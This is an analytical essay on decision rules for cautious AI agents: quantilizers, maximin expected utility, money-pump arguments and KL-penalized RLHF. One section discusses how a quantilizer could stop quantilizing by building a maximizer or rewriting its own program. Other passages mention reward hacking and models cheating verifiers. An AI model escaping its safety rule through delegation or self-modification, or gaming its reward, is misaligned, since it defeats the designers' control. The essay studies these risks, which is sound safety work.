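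The coin helps because the prior that is worst for one bet is best for the other, and the bets don't have to be equally good. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, describes a traveller choosing between a short trip with a tight connection and a longer trip with a safe one. The first flight has a probability of delay between 0.2 and 0.7. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 if the flight is punctual and 0 if it is late. The long trip is worth 0.9 if the flight is late, because the traveller is glad to have played safe, but only 0.2 if it is punctual. The lowest expected utility is 0.3 for the short trip and 0.34 for the long trip. Choosing between them with a fair coin raises it to 0.495.

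Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms that resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's but include a weaker form of independence. Mixing a third option into both sides of a comparison must preserve the preference only if the third option gives the same result in every state, because an option whose results vary might offset the risks of one side but not the other. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which means that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. An agent satisfies these axioms, along with the usual ones about ordering, continuity and monotonicity, exactly when it maximizes its lowest expected utility over some set of priors. If that set contains only one prior, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer and gains nothing from randomizing. The axioms therefore permit a preference for randomizing but don't require one.

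### Does the state depend on the coin?

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, the state comes first, and a mixture then gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state. Raiffa's bettor may instead toss the coin before anyone draws the ball.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out that there are then two ways to value the coin. The bettor can consider each colour of ball in turn and find an even chance of winning either way, for a value of 0.5. Or the bettor can consider each side of the coin in turn. Heads leads to a bet on red, which is worth 0.3, and tails leads to a bet on black, which is also worth 0.3. The coin is then worth 0.3, no more than either bet. If ρ(f) is the probability of choosing option f, the two values are

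min over P of Σ ρ(f) × E_P[u(f)] and Σ ρ(f) × min over P of E_P[u(f)].

The first value is calculated using one worst-case prior for the whole lottery. The second uses a separate worst-case prior for each result of the toss, so it can never be higher than the first.

Saito considers both methods legitimate and thinks the second is more natural if the draw comes after the toss. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey reach a related conclusion in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*. An agent that sticks to its plans as it learns more is indifferent to randomizing before the ambiguity resolves, but it can strictly prefer some ways of randomizing afterwards.

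The physical order seems to matter less than whether the coin can affect the state. If someone filled the urn yesterday and the coin is fair, the bettor learns nothing about the balls from the toss. No single mixture of balls is bad for both colours, so both bets could do badly only if the contents changed with the toss. That would require something like the adversary who gets a copy of the random string in advance.

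The second method may still describe how the bettor values the chosen bet after seeing the coin, which matters if the bettor can toss again.

### What choices reveal about the coin

Under Saito's axioms, an agent's choices reveal which method it uses. The agent first chooses a set of options and later picks one from that set, perhaps by tossing an unobservable mental coin. Most of the axioms adapt Gilboa and Schmeidler's to sets, but two are new. The first, dominance, says that the agent must like set A at least as much as set B if, for every way of randomizing over B, there is a way of randomizing over A that is at least as good by both methods. The second says that if the agent likes a guaranteed payoff at least as much as a pair of options, it gains nothing from adding the pair to the guaranteed payoff.

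An agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when it values a set at the highest number it can reach, by choosing ρ, in

δ × (value by state) + (1 − δ) × (value by toss).

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of belief that randomizing removes the effects of ambiguity. With p between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet on a colour that the experimenter has fixed is worth 0.3, because the agent has nothing to randomize over. A free choice of colour is worth 0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ). An agent that is indifferent between this choice and a certain payoff of 0.4 has δ = 0.5.

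This creates a problem for experimenters who let their subjects choose a colour. A subject with δ = 1 values that choice at 0.5, the same as a bet on the known urn, and so appears not to mind ambiguity. The subject's dislike of ambiguity shows only when someone else picks the colour. Ellsberg's questions fixed the colour when they compared the two urns, so subjects could not use Raiffa's coin to pick one.

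### When do random decisions lower risk?

In robust optimization, planners look for the decision that does best under the worst probability distribution in some set. They usually consider only deterministic decisions. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, investigated when this is a mistake.

In one example from Delage and colleagues, an urn holds balls of K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, loses 1 if the drawn ball has that colour, and wins 1 otherwise. Any definite choice could lose for certain, because all the balls might be that colour. A player who names a colour at random loses on average once in K games, whatever the urn contains, so the expected payoff is 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 with ten colours. Delage and colleagues use this game to prove that, for any ambiguity-averse measure of risk that meets some mild conditions, there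 is a problem in which a random decision beats every definite one.

Randomizing may be unnecessary if the planner can blend the options. A manager who can split the budget evenly between two projects gets the same protection without randomizing, and Delage and colleagues show that randomizing never helps when both the risk measure and the set of available decisions are convex. Randomizing is useful when the options can't be divided, as when a driver must choose a single route.

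In their project-selection example, a manager must choose one of five projects. Each has a high and a low payoff, and the best guess is that the two are equally likely. Project 5 has the highest average, about $2.53 million, but its low payoff is only $0.22 million. The probabilities may differ from the best guess, but their total shift across all five projects is limited. In the worst case, project 5 always pays its low amount, and no other project guarantees more than $0.22 million.

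Delage and colleagues report that the best mixture guarantees $0.55 million. This figure doesn't fit their stated assumptions, because the mixture they list averages only $0.54 million even if the best guess is correct. Their conclusion still holds, because choosing projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 guarantees about $1.04 million. Mixing helps here because the limit is shared, as it is in the quantilizer's cost bound.

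Randomizing can lower some measures of risk even when the manager knows all the probabilities. Suppose the manager measures risk as the average squared shortfall below the mean payoff, minus the mean payoff, so lower is better. Project 3 is the best single choice, with a score of 0.05, and projects 1 and 5 are the worst, with 0.15 each. But choosing project 1 with probability 0.63 and project 5 with probability 0.37 scores −0.054. Mixing in project 1 lowers the overall mean, so project 5's low payoff is no longer far below it. Under many other measures, including value-at-risk, randomizing never helps when the probabilities are known.

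### From urns to hidden costs

For a quantilizer, the state is the assignment of hidden costs to actions, and the set of admissible assignments takes the place of the set of priors. A prior over admissible assignments gives each action an expected cost, and these expected costs also satisfy the bound, so the worst prior is no worse for the quantilizer than the worst assignment. In the ten-action example, the 0.3-quantilizer's guarantee of 7.33 is its maximin expected utility, and no other rule has a higher one.

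That number depends on valuing the draw separately in each state. If the hidden loss of 5 could instead always fall on whichever action the agent draws, the quantilizer would get 5, 4 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 4, while the maximizer would get 5. Whether quantilizing makes sense therefore depends on a fact about the world, namely whether the loss can depend on the draw, as well as on an attitude to ambiguity.

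For most side effects, the hidden harm from an action doesn't depend on the random draw that selected it. A trading plan that would crash the market, for example, would do so however it was selected. This assumption is less safe if other people can respond to the chosen action, as when a competitor can see the agent's plan and then sabotage it.

Designers who are unsure whether the hidden cost is fixed or follows the draw can use Saito's δ. The part that follows the draw takes the same 5 points from every action, so only the fixed part affects which rule is best. The designers should therefore choose q as if the cost bound were δ × k. With δ = 0.5, the best q falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and below δ = 0.2 the agent should maximize. This simple adjustment works here because γ gives all ten actions the same probability.

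Even with fixed costs, 7.33 is the quantilizer's average over its random draw, not a guaranteed minimum. If a3 has the hidden cost and the quantilizer draws a3, the true value is 3, whereas the maximizer never gets less than 5. Someone who cares only about the worst possible outcome should therefore prefer the maximizer. Preferring the quantilizer requires being cautious about unknown probabilities but willing to average over known ones. This is easier to accept for an agent that faces the same choice many times with the same hidden costs, because the quantilizer's average result then settles at 7.33 or more, while a maximizer that can't detect a cost on a1 gets 5 every time.

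Ambiguity about value can also limit how many actions are worth mixing. Loseto and Lucia (2023), in *Deliberate Randomization under Risk*, study an agent that knows the probabilities but has several utility functions and ranks each choice by the lowest evaluation any of them gives it. They prove that an agent with two utility functions never needs to mix more than two actions. Each hidden-cost assignment gives a different candidate for V, so designers who have narrowed V down to two candidates don't need a slice of three or more actions.

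### Is the worst case the right thing to care about?

Maximin expected utility depends only on the worst prior. The 0.3-quantilizer gives up a point whenever there are no hidden costs, yet designers following the rule would choose it even if they thought hidden costs were very unlikely, as long as they couldn't rule them out. This is hard to defend if they have any confidence in that judgment.

Ellsberg's own rule is less extreme. It gives a weight w to an option's expected utility under the agent's best guess and 1 − w to its lowest expected utility, where w measures confidence in the guess. Suppose the best guess is that the hidden cost of 5 is equally likely to be on any of the ten actions. A rule's value is then

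average proxy score − 0.5w − 5(1 − w) × (highest probability it gives any action).

The second term is the same for every rule, so the agent should again quantilize, but as if the cost bound were (1 − w) × k. With w = 0.5 the best q is 0.2, and above w = 0.8 the agent should maximize. A moderately cautious agent should therefore still quantilize, but act more like a maximizer.

Some people prefer ambiguity. A minority of Ellsberg's subjects chose the unknown urn, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable than the majority. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that gives a weight α to the highest expected utility and 1 − α to the lowest. A bet on red is then worth 0.7α + 0.3(1 − α), which is more than the coin's 0.5 if α is above 1/2. Ambiguity is therefore a reason to randomize only if the agent dislikes it. Designers might say they dislike it because a mistake could be disastrous.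 A Bayesian can answer that V already includes how bad a disaster would be, so any extra caution needs a separate argument.

The designers also have to choose the set of admissible costs. Suppose they learn that only a1 and a2 could have hidden costs, still adding up to at most 5. The agent should then take a3 every time, which guarantees 8, and it has no reason to randomize. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that an agent satisfying the axioms acts as if it had some set of priors, but not which set it should have. A Bayesian has the same difficulty choosing a single prior, which requires even more detail. The cost bound requires less, but it leaves out whatever else the designers know about where the costs might be.

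### Minimax regret

In 1951, Savage proposed minimax regret, a different rule for uncertainty without probabilities. An option's regret in a given state is the best expected value available in that state minus the option's own, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret in this sense is a difference in value, but Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that tossing a coin can also spare people the feeling of regret. A diner who is 51% sure that one restaurant is better might still toss a coin, because a disappointing meal is easier to accept as bad luck. That changes what the meal is worth to the diner, but an agent that feels no regret does not have this reason to randomize.

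In the ten-action example, the maximizer's regret can reach 4, because if a1 has a hidden cost of 5, the maximizer gets 5, whereas a2 would have given 9. The 0.3-quantilizer's regret can reach 2.67, when the cost is on a2 or a3. The best rule by Savage's standard takes a1 with probability 7/15 and a2 and a3 with probability 4/15 each, which limits regret to 2.13. Unlike the quantilizer, it favours a1, because a cost on a1 also lowers the best value available. This rule guarantees an expected true value of 6.87, which is lower than the quantilizer's 7.33.

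Minimax regret's ranking of two options can depend on a third, which is a well-known drawback. Sinn (1980) finds it unconvincing for the value of one option to depend on all the others available. Suppose option A pays 6 in one state and 3 in another, while B pays 4 and 7. If the agent must pick one without randomizing, the largest regret is 4 for A and 2 for B, so it should pick B. Now add an option C that pays 11 and 0. The largest regrets become 5 for A, 7 for B and 7 for C, so the agent should switch to A, even though it doesn't choose C. Under maximin, the agent should pick B in both cases, because each option's value depends only on its own payoffs.

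## Do coherence arguments show that a quantilizer can be exploited?

An agent that follows maximin expected utility can value a random draw more than any of its possible results. In the ten-action example, the 0.3-quantilizer's draw guarantees 7.33, but a1, a2 and a3 guarantee only 5, 4 and 3 when the agent takes one of them for certain. No expected-utility maximizer has these preferences, because they violate the independence axiom. The agent prefers a1 to a2. If we mix each half and half with a1, the first mixture is still a1 and guarantees 5, but the second guarantees 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, so the preference reverses. According to coherence arguments, such an agent will sooner or later pay for something it could have had for free.

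### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose the administrator spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life and turns down $10,000 of hygiene training that would save a hundred. Moving the money would save more lives. If no such change would save more lives, the spending fits a single price per life, apart from complications with very large purchases. Yudkowsky holds that many theorems follow this pattern, and that an agent whose choices don't fit any probabilities and utilities must be following a dominated strategy somewhere.

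Thornley's objection in *there are no coherence theorems* depends on what the usual results state. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that lose money overall, but they don't constrain its preferences. One commenter replied that these are still theorems about coherence and that their assumptions seem reasonable. Thornley answered that the objection was only to the claim about dominated strategies.

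The complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, it states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some prior that gives every possible state a positive probability. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. The ten-action example satisfies both assumptions because true value is a number, and there the theorem supports the quantilizer. The 0.3-quantilizer is undominated, so such a prior must exist. One puts the hidden cost of 5 on a1 with probability 0.5, on a2 with probability 0.3 and on a3 with probability 0.1, and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other seven actions and the possibility of no hidden cost. The top three actions are then worth 7.5 each and no other action is worth more than 7, so drawing among the three maximizes expected true value. Someone who saw only the draw could not call the agent incoherent.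 But an expected-utility maximizer could not strictly prefer the draw to all three actions under any prior.

A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023), restates the general claim as a precise conjecture about one-player games and then refutes it. In the counterexample, a player either refuses to play or picks a whole number, and a player who picks wins unless the number matches a hidden one. Refusing is undominated, because any pick might match, but it never maximizes expected utility. If winning is better than refusing by W and losing is worse by L, picking a number has higher expected utility than refusing whenever its chance of a match is below W/(W + L), and any prior over infinitely many numbers gives some of them a chance that low. A commenter thought the test was too lenient, since a player who refuses every good bet because it might lose leaves "free money on the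 table", which is also a fair complaint about worst-case rules in general. The conjecture holds for games that last one turn, like the ten-action example.

Maximizing expected utility doesn't always prevent domination either. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* uses the fact that Savage's theory requires infinitely many states and allows every one of them to have probability zero. Number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose one act pays 1/n more than another in state n, so it is better in every state. If each state has probability zero, the first thousand together do too. The extra payment in the rest is below 1/1,000, so the difference in expected utility is also below 1/1,000. The same reasoning works for a million or any other number, so the difference is zero and the agent is indifferent between the two acts. The usual fix is to require that probabilities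 add up over infinitely many states too, which Savage did not want to assume. This problem doesn't affect the ten-action example, which needs only eleven states, but it weakens the claim that Savage's axioms alone protect an agent from dominated choices.

### Paying to draw again

Even without a general theorem, a critic can try to describe a series of trades that would exploit a particular agent, which philosophers call a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues that agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence can be exploited this way. A money pump counts only if the agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what offers it would face.

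Thornley's defence against such pumps is to give up completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. An agent with incomplete preferences like these can avoid every pump for completeness if it never picks an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Gustafsson's argument for independence assumes completeness, so Thornley considers it unsuccessful too. But a maximin agent can't use this defence, because it gives every lottery a number, which makes its preferences complete and transitive. Independence is the only one of the three axioms it violates.

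In Zollman's example, the traveller who can't decide between two flights asks a friend to toss the coin, and the friend says it came up for the short trip. The short trip has a lower guarantee than the toss did, so the traveller now wishes the friend hadn't revealed the result and wants another toss. The traveller would even prefer the long trip, because its guarantee is slightly higher than the short trip's.

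An agent that judges everything by its guarantee has the same problem in the ten-action example. If it draws a1, it learns nothing about the hidden costs, so a1 guarantees 5 and a new draw guarantees 7.33. The agent will therefore pay up to 2.33 to draw again, and up to 3.33 after a2 or 4.33 after a3. Someone who controls the random number generator can charge 2 for every new draw, and the agent will pay each time. Four redraws cost 8, which is more than the 7.33 the lottery guaranteed. In return, the agent gets only another draw from the same lottery, so a policy of keeping the first draw would have been better in every state.

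If the agent has its own random number generator, it can redraw without paying anyone, so it will redraw forever and never act, even if nobody tries to exploit it.

Foresight reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent knows it will get exactly five offers to redraw. It also knows it will accept the last one whatever it is holding, so paying for an earlier redraw would be pointless. It turns down the first four offers and pays 2 for the fifth. Before the first draw, it would pay almost 2 to stop the seller from making the offers. Either way, it pays for a lottery it could have had for nothing, and it knew this would happen, so the pump meets Gustafsson's definition.

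The pump doesn't work on a quantilizer as Taylor defined it, because that agent ranks options by proxy score and never calculates a guarantee. If it has drawn a1, a2 or a3, keeping the action scores 10, 9 or 8, while paying 2 for a new draw scores 9 − 2 = 7. It will refuse to pay if refusing has probability at least q under γ.

Free redraws would still be dangerous for such an agent if it could choose when to use them. The plan that scores highest on the proxy is to keep drawing until a1 comes up, which makes the agent a maximizer and lowers its guarantee to 5. Rerunning a quantilizer until it produces the highest-scoring action would have the same effect, even if people did the rerunning.

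### The guarantee belongs to the policy

Defenders can reply that 7.33 is the value of the procedure for choosing an action, not of the action drawn, and that it doesn't change when the agent learns which action it drew.

The agent in the money pump makes the mistake of switching between Saito's two methods. It evaluates the next draw as a whole against one worst case, but evaluates the action it has just drawn against a separate worst case. If it used separate worst cases throughout, it would value the draw at only 4, take a1 for certain and never pay to redraw. If it used a single worst case throughout, it would judge only whole policies, and would reject "always pay to redraw" because it is plainly worse than "keep the first draw".

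However, the guarantee gives designers little help in judging an action once it has been drawn. Suppose the agent has drawn a3 and an engineer must decide whether to let it proceed. The engineer knows that the policy averages at least 7.33, but a3 itself could be worth only 3. If the engineer judges a3 by the lower figure and can order a new draw, they are in the same position as the agent that pays to redraw.

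### Carrying out the plan

A second reply is that an agent can do what it planned to do. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post, builds on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it meets two conditions. These are dynamic consistency, which means that it follows through on its plans, and consequentialism, which here means that each choice depends only on what can still happen. The post recommends keeping dynamic consistency and dropping consequentialism, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called "resolute choice". A resolute agent compares complete plans at the start, picks the best, and carries it out without re-evaluating. In the ten-action example, it plans to draw once and keep the result, so it turns down every offer to redraw.

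Following Gustafsson, Thornley objected in the comments that a resolute agent that turns down a redraw either still prefers the redraw, and so acts against its own preferences, or has changed its preferences, which leaves the original ones undefended. The post's author answered that the preferences were about whole plans from the start, so they haven't changed. Another commenter found it odd to avoid money pumps by dropping consequentialism, since an agent that ignores what can still happen may also pass up money it could have gained.

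In this example, the resolute agent gives up very little. If it has drawn a1, paying 2 for a new draw gains 0.33 if the hidden cost is on a1 and loses at least 3 otherwise. The redraw looks attractive only because the agent ignores the second case.

Thornley's dilemma is also less serious for designers than for a person who has to live with the choice, because designers can write a program that draws an action and carries it out without reconsidering. But this removes a useful check. If the agent draws a3 and someone then warns it that a3 would flood a building, it should stop. The program therefore has to respond to new information about the world while ignoring the mere fact that it drew a3. This is easy when the agent draws from a list of ten actions, but harder when it draws a long plan, because studying the plan closely may reveal a flaw that nobody had noticed.

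### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave a different defense of agents that violate independence. On Machina's view, an agent that took a risk has borne it even if the risk didn't materialize, so the risk is still relevant and the agent should count it when making later choices.

One of Zollman's examples shows the appeal of this idea. A father can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert. To be fair, he tosses a coin, and it comes up for the concert. Zollman points out that the father is again about to treat his children unequally, so he seems to have the same reason to toss again. If risks already borne count, he can tell his daughter that she has had an even chance, and that a second toss would take away what her brother won.

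Similarly, an agent that has drawn a1 can take into account the two-thirds chance it had of drawing something else, which protected it against a hidden cost on a1. If it does, keeping a1 completes a lottery with a guarantee of 7.33, while paying to redraw lowers the guarantee to 5.33. The agent therefore refuses to pay, and unlike the resolute agent in Thornley's first case, it does what it prefers at the time.

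The drawback is that the agent's preferences then depend on the past. Suppose two agents are both about to take a1, one because it drew a1 and the other because it had no alternative. Both can now buy a new draw for 2. They face exactly the same possible futures, but the first should refuse and the second should accept. The first agent therefore needs an accurate record of the risks it has taken. The designers also need a rule about how far back to look, because an agent that could choose which past risks to count could justify almost anything.

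The father also has a better case than the agent, because his daughter actually received a fair chance, and that may matter to her even though she lost. But if a1 has a hidden cost of 5, the chance that the agent might have drawn a2 doesn't help the people who bear that cost. Counting risks already borne makes the agent's preferences consistent, but the designers' reasons for caring about the policy as a whole must still justify limiting average harm.

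One could also describe "a1 after a draw" and "a1 without a draw" as two different outcomes. The agent's preferences then no longer violate Independence. But if any difference in history can create a new outcome, no behaviour violates the axiom. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may prefer one to the other. This brings back the disagreement about whether the draw should matter.

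### Would a quantilizer become a maximizer?

A quantilizer can also stop quantilizing, by building a maximizer to act for it or by rewriting its own program. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilization will "tile", meaning that a quantilizer would pass its decision rule on to the agents it builds and to later versions of itself. They see no special reason for it to do so. It has a reason not to, because a maximizer scores higher on the proxy, so handing over to one will usually rank near the top of its options.

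The only safeguard against a handover is that the trusted source, γ, makes it improbable, as MIRI pointed out. If γ would hand over once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do so at most once in 10,000. That is reassuring for a single decision, but less so for an agent that makes thousands, because a handover may be permanent.

If handing over is common under γ, the protection disappears. Suppose one person in ten would give the task to an optimizer, and that doing so has the highest proxy score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will then hand over every time. If only one person in twenty would, it will hand over half the time. These figures are plausible for a task like planning delivery routes, where people routinely use optimization software.

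If the cost bound is true, it still applies to these handovers. With k = 0.5, an action that has a probability of 0.1 under γ can have a hidden cost of at most 5. But designers may believe the bound because the programs people write are too weak to do much harm. If "write an optimizer" is a single action under γ, a very capable agent could carry it out by writing a far more powerful program than any person would, with a hidden cost much larger than anything the designers had seen. If each exact program had its own probability under γ, the powerful ones would be extremely rare. So how well γ prevents delegation depends on how finely actions are defined, as well as on how often people delegate.

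Small changes may be harder to prevent than a complete handover. Few people would replace a cautious system with an unrestricted maximizer, but engineers often adjust settings. Lowering q from 0.3 to 0.1 under γ might look like routine tuning, but in the ten-action example it turns the quantilizer into a maximizer.

An agent whose goal is the guarantee itself would have a reason to keep quantilizing, because becoming a maximizer would lower its guarantee from 7.33 to 5. But the same agent pays to redraw if it re-evaluates each action it draws. It would have a reason to rewrite itself too, but only to remove the re-evaluation and act on its first draw.

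## Does a KL penalty express a preference over outcomes?

An agent that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty violates the independence axiom, as does an agent that maximizes its guarantee. The KL penalty is much more common. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually subtract this penalty from its reward to keep it close to the model they started with. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most popular way to prevent over-optimization, which can make a model produce nonsense.

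A KL-penalized agent maximizes something, but it isn't an ordinary maximizer with a richer utility function, because the penalty applies to the agent's probability distribution over actions rather than to any outcome.

### How the penalty leads to softmax

The agent chooses its probabilities P to maximize

Σ P(a) × U(a) − β × Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/γ(a)).

The first sum is the expected proxy score. The second is the KL divergence from γ, which is zero if P equals γ and positive otherwise. To find the best P, let Z be the average of exp(U/β) under γ, and let S be the softmax distribution:

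S(a) = γ(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(a) = β log(S(a)/γ(a)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for U(a) in the objective, γ cancels out and leaves

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of P from S).

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses this identity to prove that softmax is the only optimal policy. The first term doesn't depend on P, and the divergence in the second is zero only if P equals S.

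In the ten-action example with β = 1, softmax takes a1 63% of the time, a2 23%, a3 9%, and the other seven actions 5% between them. Its average proxy score is 9.42 and its KL divergence is 1.26, so its penalized score is 8.16. Always taking a1 has a penalized score of only 10 − log 10 = 7.70.

### Why no utility function can replace the penalty

One can fold the penalty into the reward, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) do in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Each action is then worth

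U(a) + β log γ(a) − β log P(a).

The last term makes an action's value depend on how likely the agent was to take it. Taking a1 is worth 7.70 to an agent that was certain to take it and 8.16 to one that follows softmax. The same was true of rock in rock-paper-scissors because of the opponent, but here there is no opponent. Wolpert (2004) made a similar point in *Information Theory* about players who are penalized for the computation their strategies require. The penalty depends on the whole distribution rather than on the move a player draws from it, so we can call such a player perfectly rational only if we let its cost function depend on probabilities as well as moves.

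This is why the agent violates independence. Always taking a1 has a penalized score of 7.70 and always taking a2 has 6.70, so the agent prefers a1. An equal mixture of the two scores 9.5 − log 5 = 7.89, which is higher than either. Mixing both options half and half with a1 reverses the preference, because the first option is still a1 while the second becomes this higher-scoring mixture.

No fixed utility function over outcomes could produce the same choices for the same reasons. By the averaging argument, softmax could maximize expected utility only if all ten actions tied for best, and the agent would then be just as happy always taking a10. (A utility function that varies at random can produce softmax's probabilities, but that is a different theory of the agent.)

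Designers might try to avoid the problem by giving the agent a fixed bonus for actions that are likely under γ, which amounts to keeping β log γ(a) and dropping the last term. The bonus depends only on the action, so the averaging argument applies again and the agent has no reason to randomize. Suppose γ assigns probability 0.01 to a1, 0.19 to a2 and 0.1 to each of the others. With β = 1, a2 has the highest total, so the agent always takes it. Softmax takes a2 69% of the time, a3 13% and a1 10%.

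### Same outcomes, different penalties

The penalty can also differ between policies that lead to the same outcomes. Suppose a robot can carry out a1 with either hand, and γ uses each hand with probability 0.05. Always doing a1 with the left hand has a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.00, and a penalized score of 7.00. Doing a1 with a hand chosen at random has a divergence of log 10, or 2.30, and a score of 7.70. Similarly, a language model that always gives an answer in the same words gets a larger penalty than one that varies the wording as γ does.

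Developers could instead measure the divergence between distributions of outcomes. The two robot policies would then get the same penalty, and the agent would have a preference over lotteries. That preference would still violate independence, because the penalty would not be an average of fixed values assigned to outcomes.

What a KL penalty measures can greatly affect the result. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original policy in its actions, but its patients' glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. With a KL penalty on actions, the best true reward was −73.4 (in thousands), slightly worse than the original policy's −72.6. When the penalty also covered the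 situations the agent reached, true reward rose to −48.9.

### Is there a sensible reason for the penalty?

An objective can make sense without being an expected utility, but the fact that an agent maximizes it is not enough to justify it. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) points out that one can always construct an objective that a given policy maximizes.

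Korbak and colleagues justify the penalty by treating training as Bayesian inference. The original model γ is the prior, exp(U/β) is the likelihood, and softmax is the posterior. Pure reward maximization would make a language model repeat its highest-scoring response. They argue that nobody wants this, even if the reward is perfect. A Bayesian update keeps the original model's variety while making good responses more likely.

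A quantilizer fits this account too. Its likelihood is 1 for actions above the cut and 0 for those below.

The Bayesian account explains where softmax's probabilities come from, but not why an agent should sample from them. Someone who thinks a1 has a 63% chance of being the right action should take it every time rather than sampling. Sampling makes more sense for a system meant to imitate a range of behaviour. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes this view of language models and treats reward training as a way to condition a predictor, where a stronger KL penalty produces a smaller update.

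The "evidence" is also something the designers choose, so nothing stops them from using it twice. Some developers periodically replace γ with the model they have trained so far. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that doing this until the model has trained against k successive references has the same ideal solution as dividing β by k. In the ten-action example, a second round lowers β from 1 to 0.5 and raises the probability of a1 from 63% to 86%. After enough rounds the agent is a maximizer. (In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference gave more true reward than lowering β directly, so the route to the solution matters as well.)

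Ortega and Lee discuss a second justification, in which the penalty represents the effort of thinking. An agent starts with a habitual policy γ and spends effort improving it. It tries to maximize U but runs out of resources, so to an outside observer it seems to be maximizing U minus an information penalty. This agent has ordinary goals, but it would stop randomizing if thinking took little enough effort, so this justification gives no reason to make a capable agent choose softly.

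Ortega and Lee's main result supports a third justification, which is closer to the case for quantilizers. Maximizing the penalized objective is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent who can lower the agent's rewards but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of each reduction. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which reward changes the agent is safe against. If the average of exp(c/β) under γ is at most 1, where the hidden cost c may be negative, then the agent's expected true value is at least its penalized score.

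Softmax therefore guarantees at least 8.16 in the ten-action example for any errors that meet this condition. The opponent's best play lowers the value of a1 by 1.84 and a2 by 0.84, and raises the values of the other eight actions, with the largest increase, 7.16, going to a10. Every action is then worth 8.16, so the agent gains nothing by changing its probabilities.

Finally, the penalty may express the designers' preferences about policies rather than the agent's preferences about outcomes. The designers want high true value and use the penalty because they don't trust the proxy. If so, they should drop it once they no longer need it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports such a case, in which a policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward model did not need a KL penalty, while a policy trained on the original proxy did much worse without one.

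This seems to be the best answer to the objection of incoherence. An agent that applied the objective afresh to each action it drew could be money-pumped with offers to redraw, and would pay up to 0.46 to replace a1. When the penalty applies only to the policy, as it does in training, the agent has no reason to redraw. But the designers still have to show that a KL penalty protects true value better than the alternatives.

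### Comparing the guarantees

How well softmax protects against hidden costs depends on what the designers know about those costs. The table compares softmax's guarantees with those of the other rules. The fourth column uses the cost bound of k = 0.5. In the last column, hidden costs can be negative but must meet Brekelmans and colleagues' condition with β = 1.

| Rule | Average proxy score | KL divergence | Guarantee with k = 0.5 | Guarantee with the exponential condition |
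|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 10 | 2.30 | 5 | 7.70 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 9.42 | 1.26 | 6.26 | 8.16 |
| 0.3-quantilizer | 9 | 1.20 | 7.33 | 7.80 |
| Imitating γ | 5.5 | 0 | 5 | 5.5 |

Each rule does best in the game that suits it. Softmax does worse with the cost bound because it gives a1 6.32 times the probability that γ does, so a hidden cost of 5 on a1 lowers its average by 3.16. Changing β doesn't help much, since no value raises softmax's guarantee above about 6.55.

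If an action has a probability of one in a million under γ, the exponential condition limits its hidden cost to 13.8, while the cost bound allows 500,000. Designers who worry about rare disasters will therefore find the exponential condition much harder to establish.

KL divergence is also a poor measure of the largest probability ratio. In the table, softmax and the 0.3-quantilizer have almost the same divergence, but softmax's largest ratio is nearly twice as high. The divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios, so even an enormous ratio adds little if the action remains fairly unlikely. An agent with a divergence of 1.26 could take a one-in-a-million action almost 12% of the time, whereas a 0.3-quantilizer could take it at most 3.3 times in a million. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that a KL limit ensures a low probability of cheating only if both the limit and the original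 model's probability of cheating are small.

### Heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if proxy scores under γ are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from γ. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very high values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

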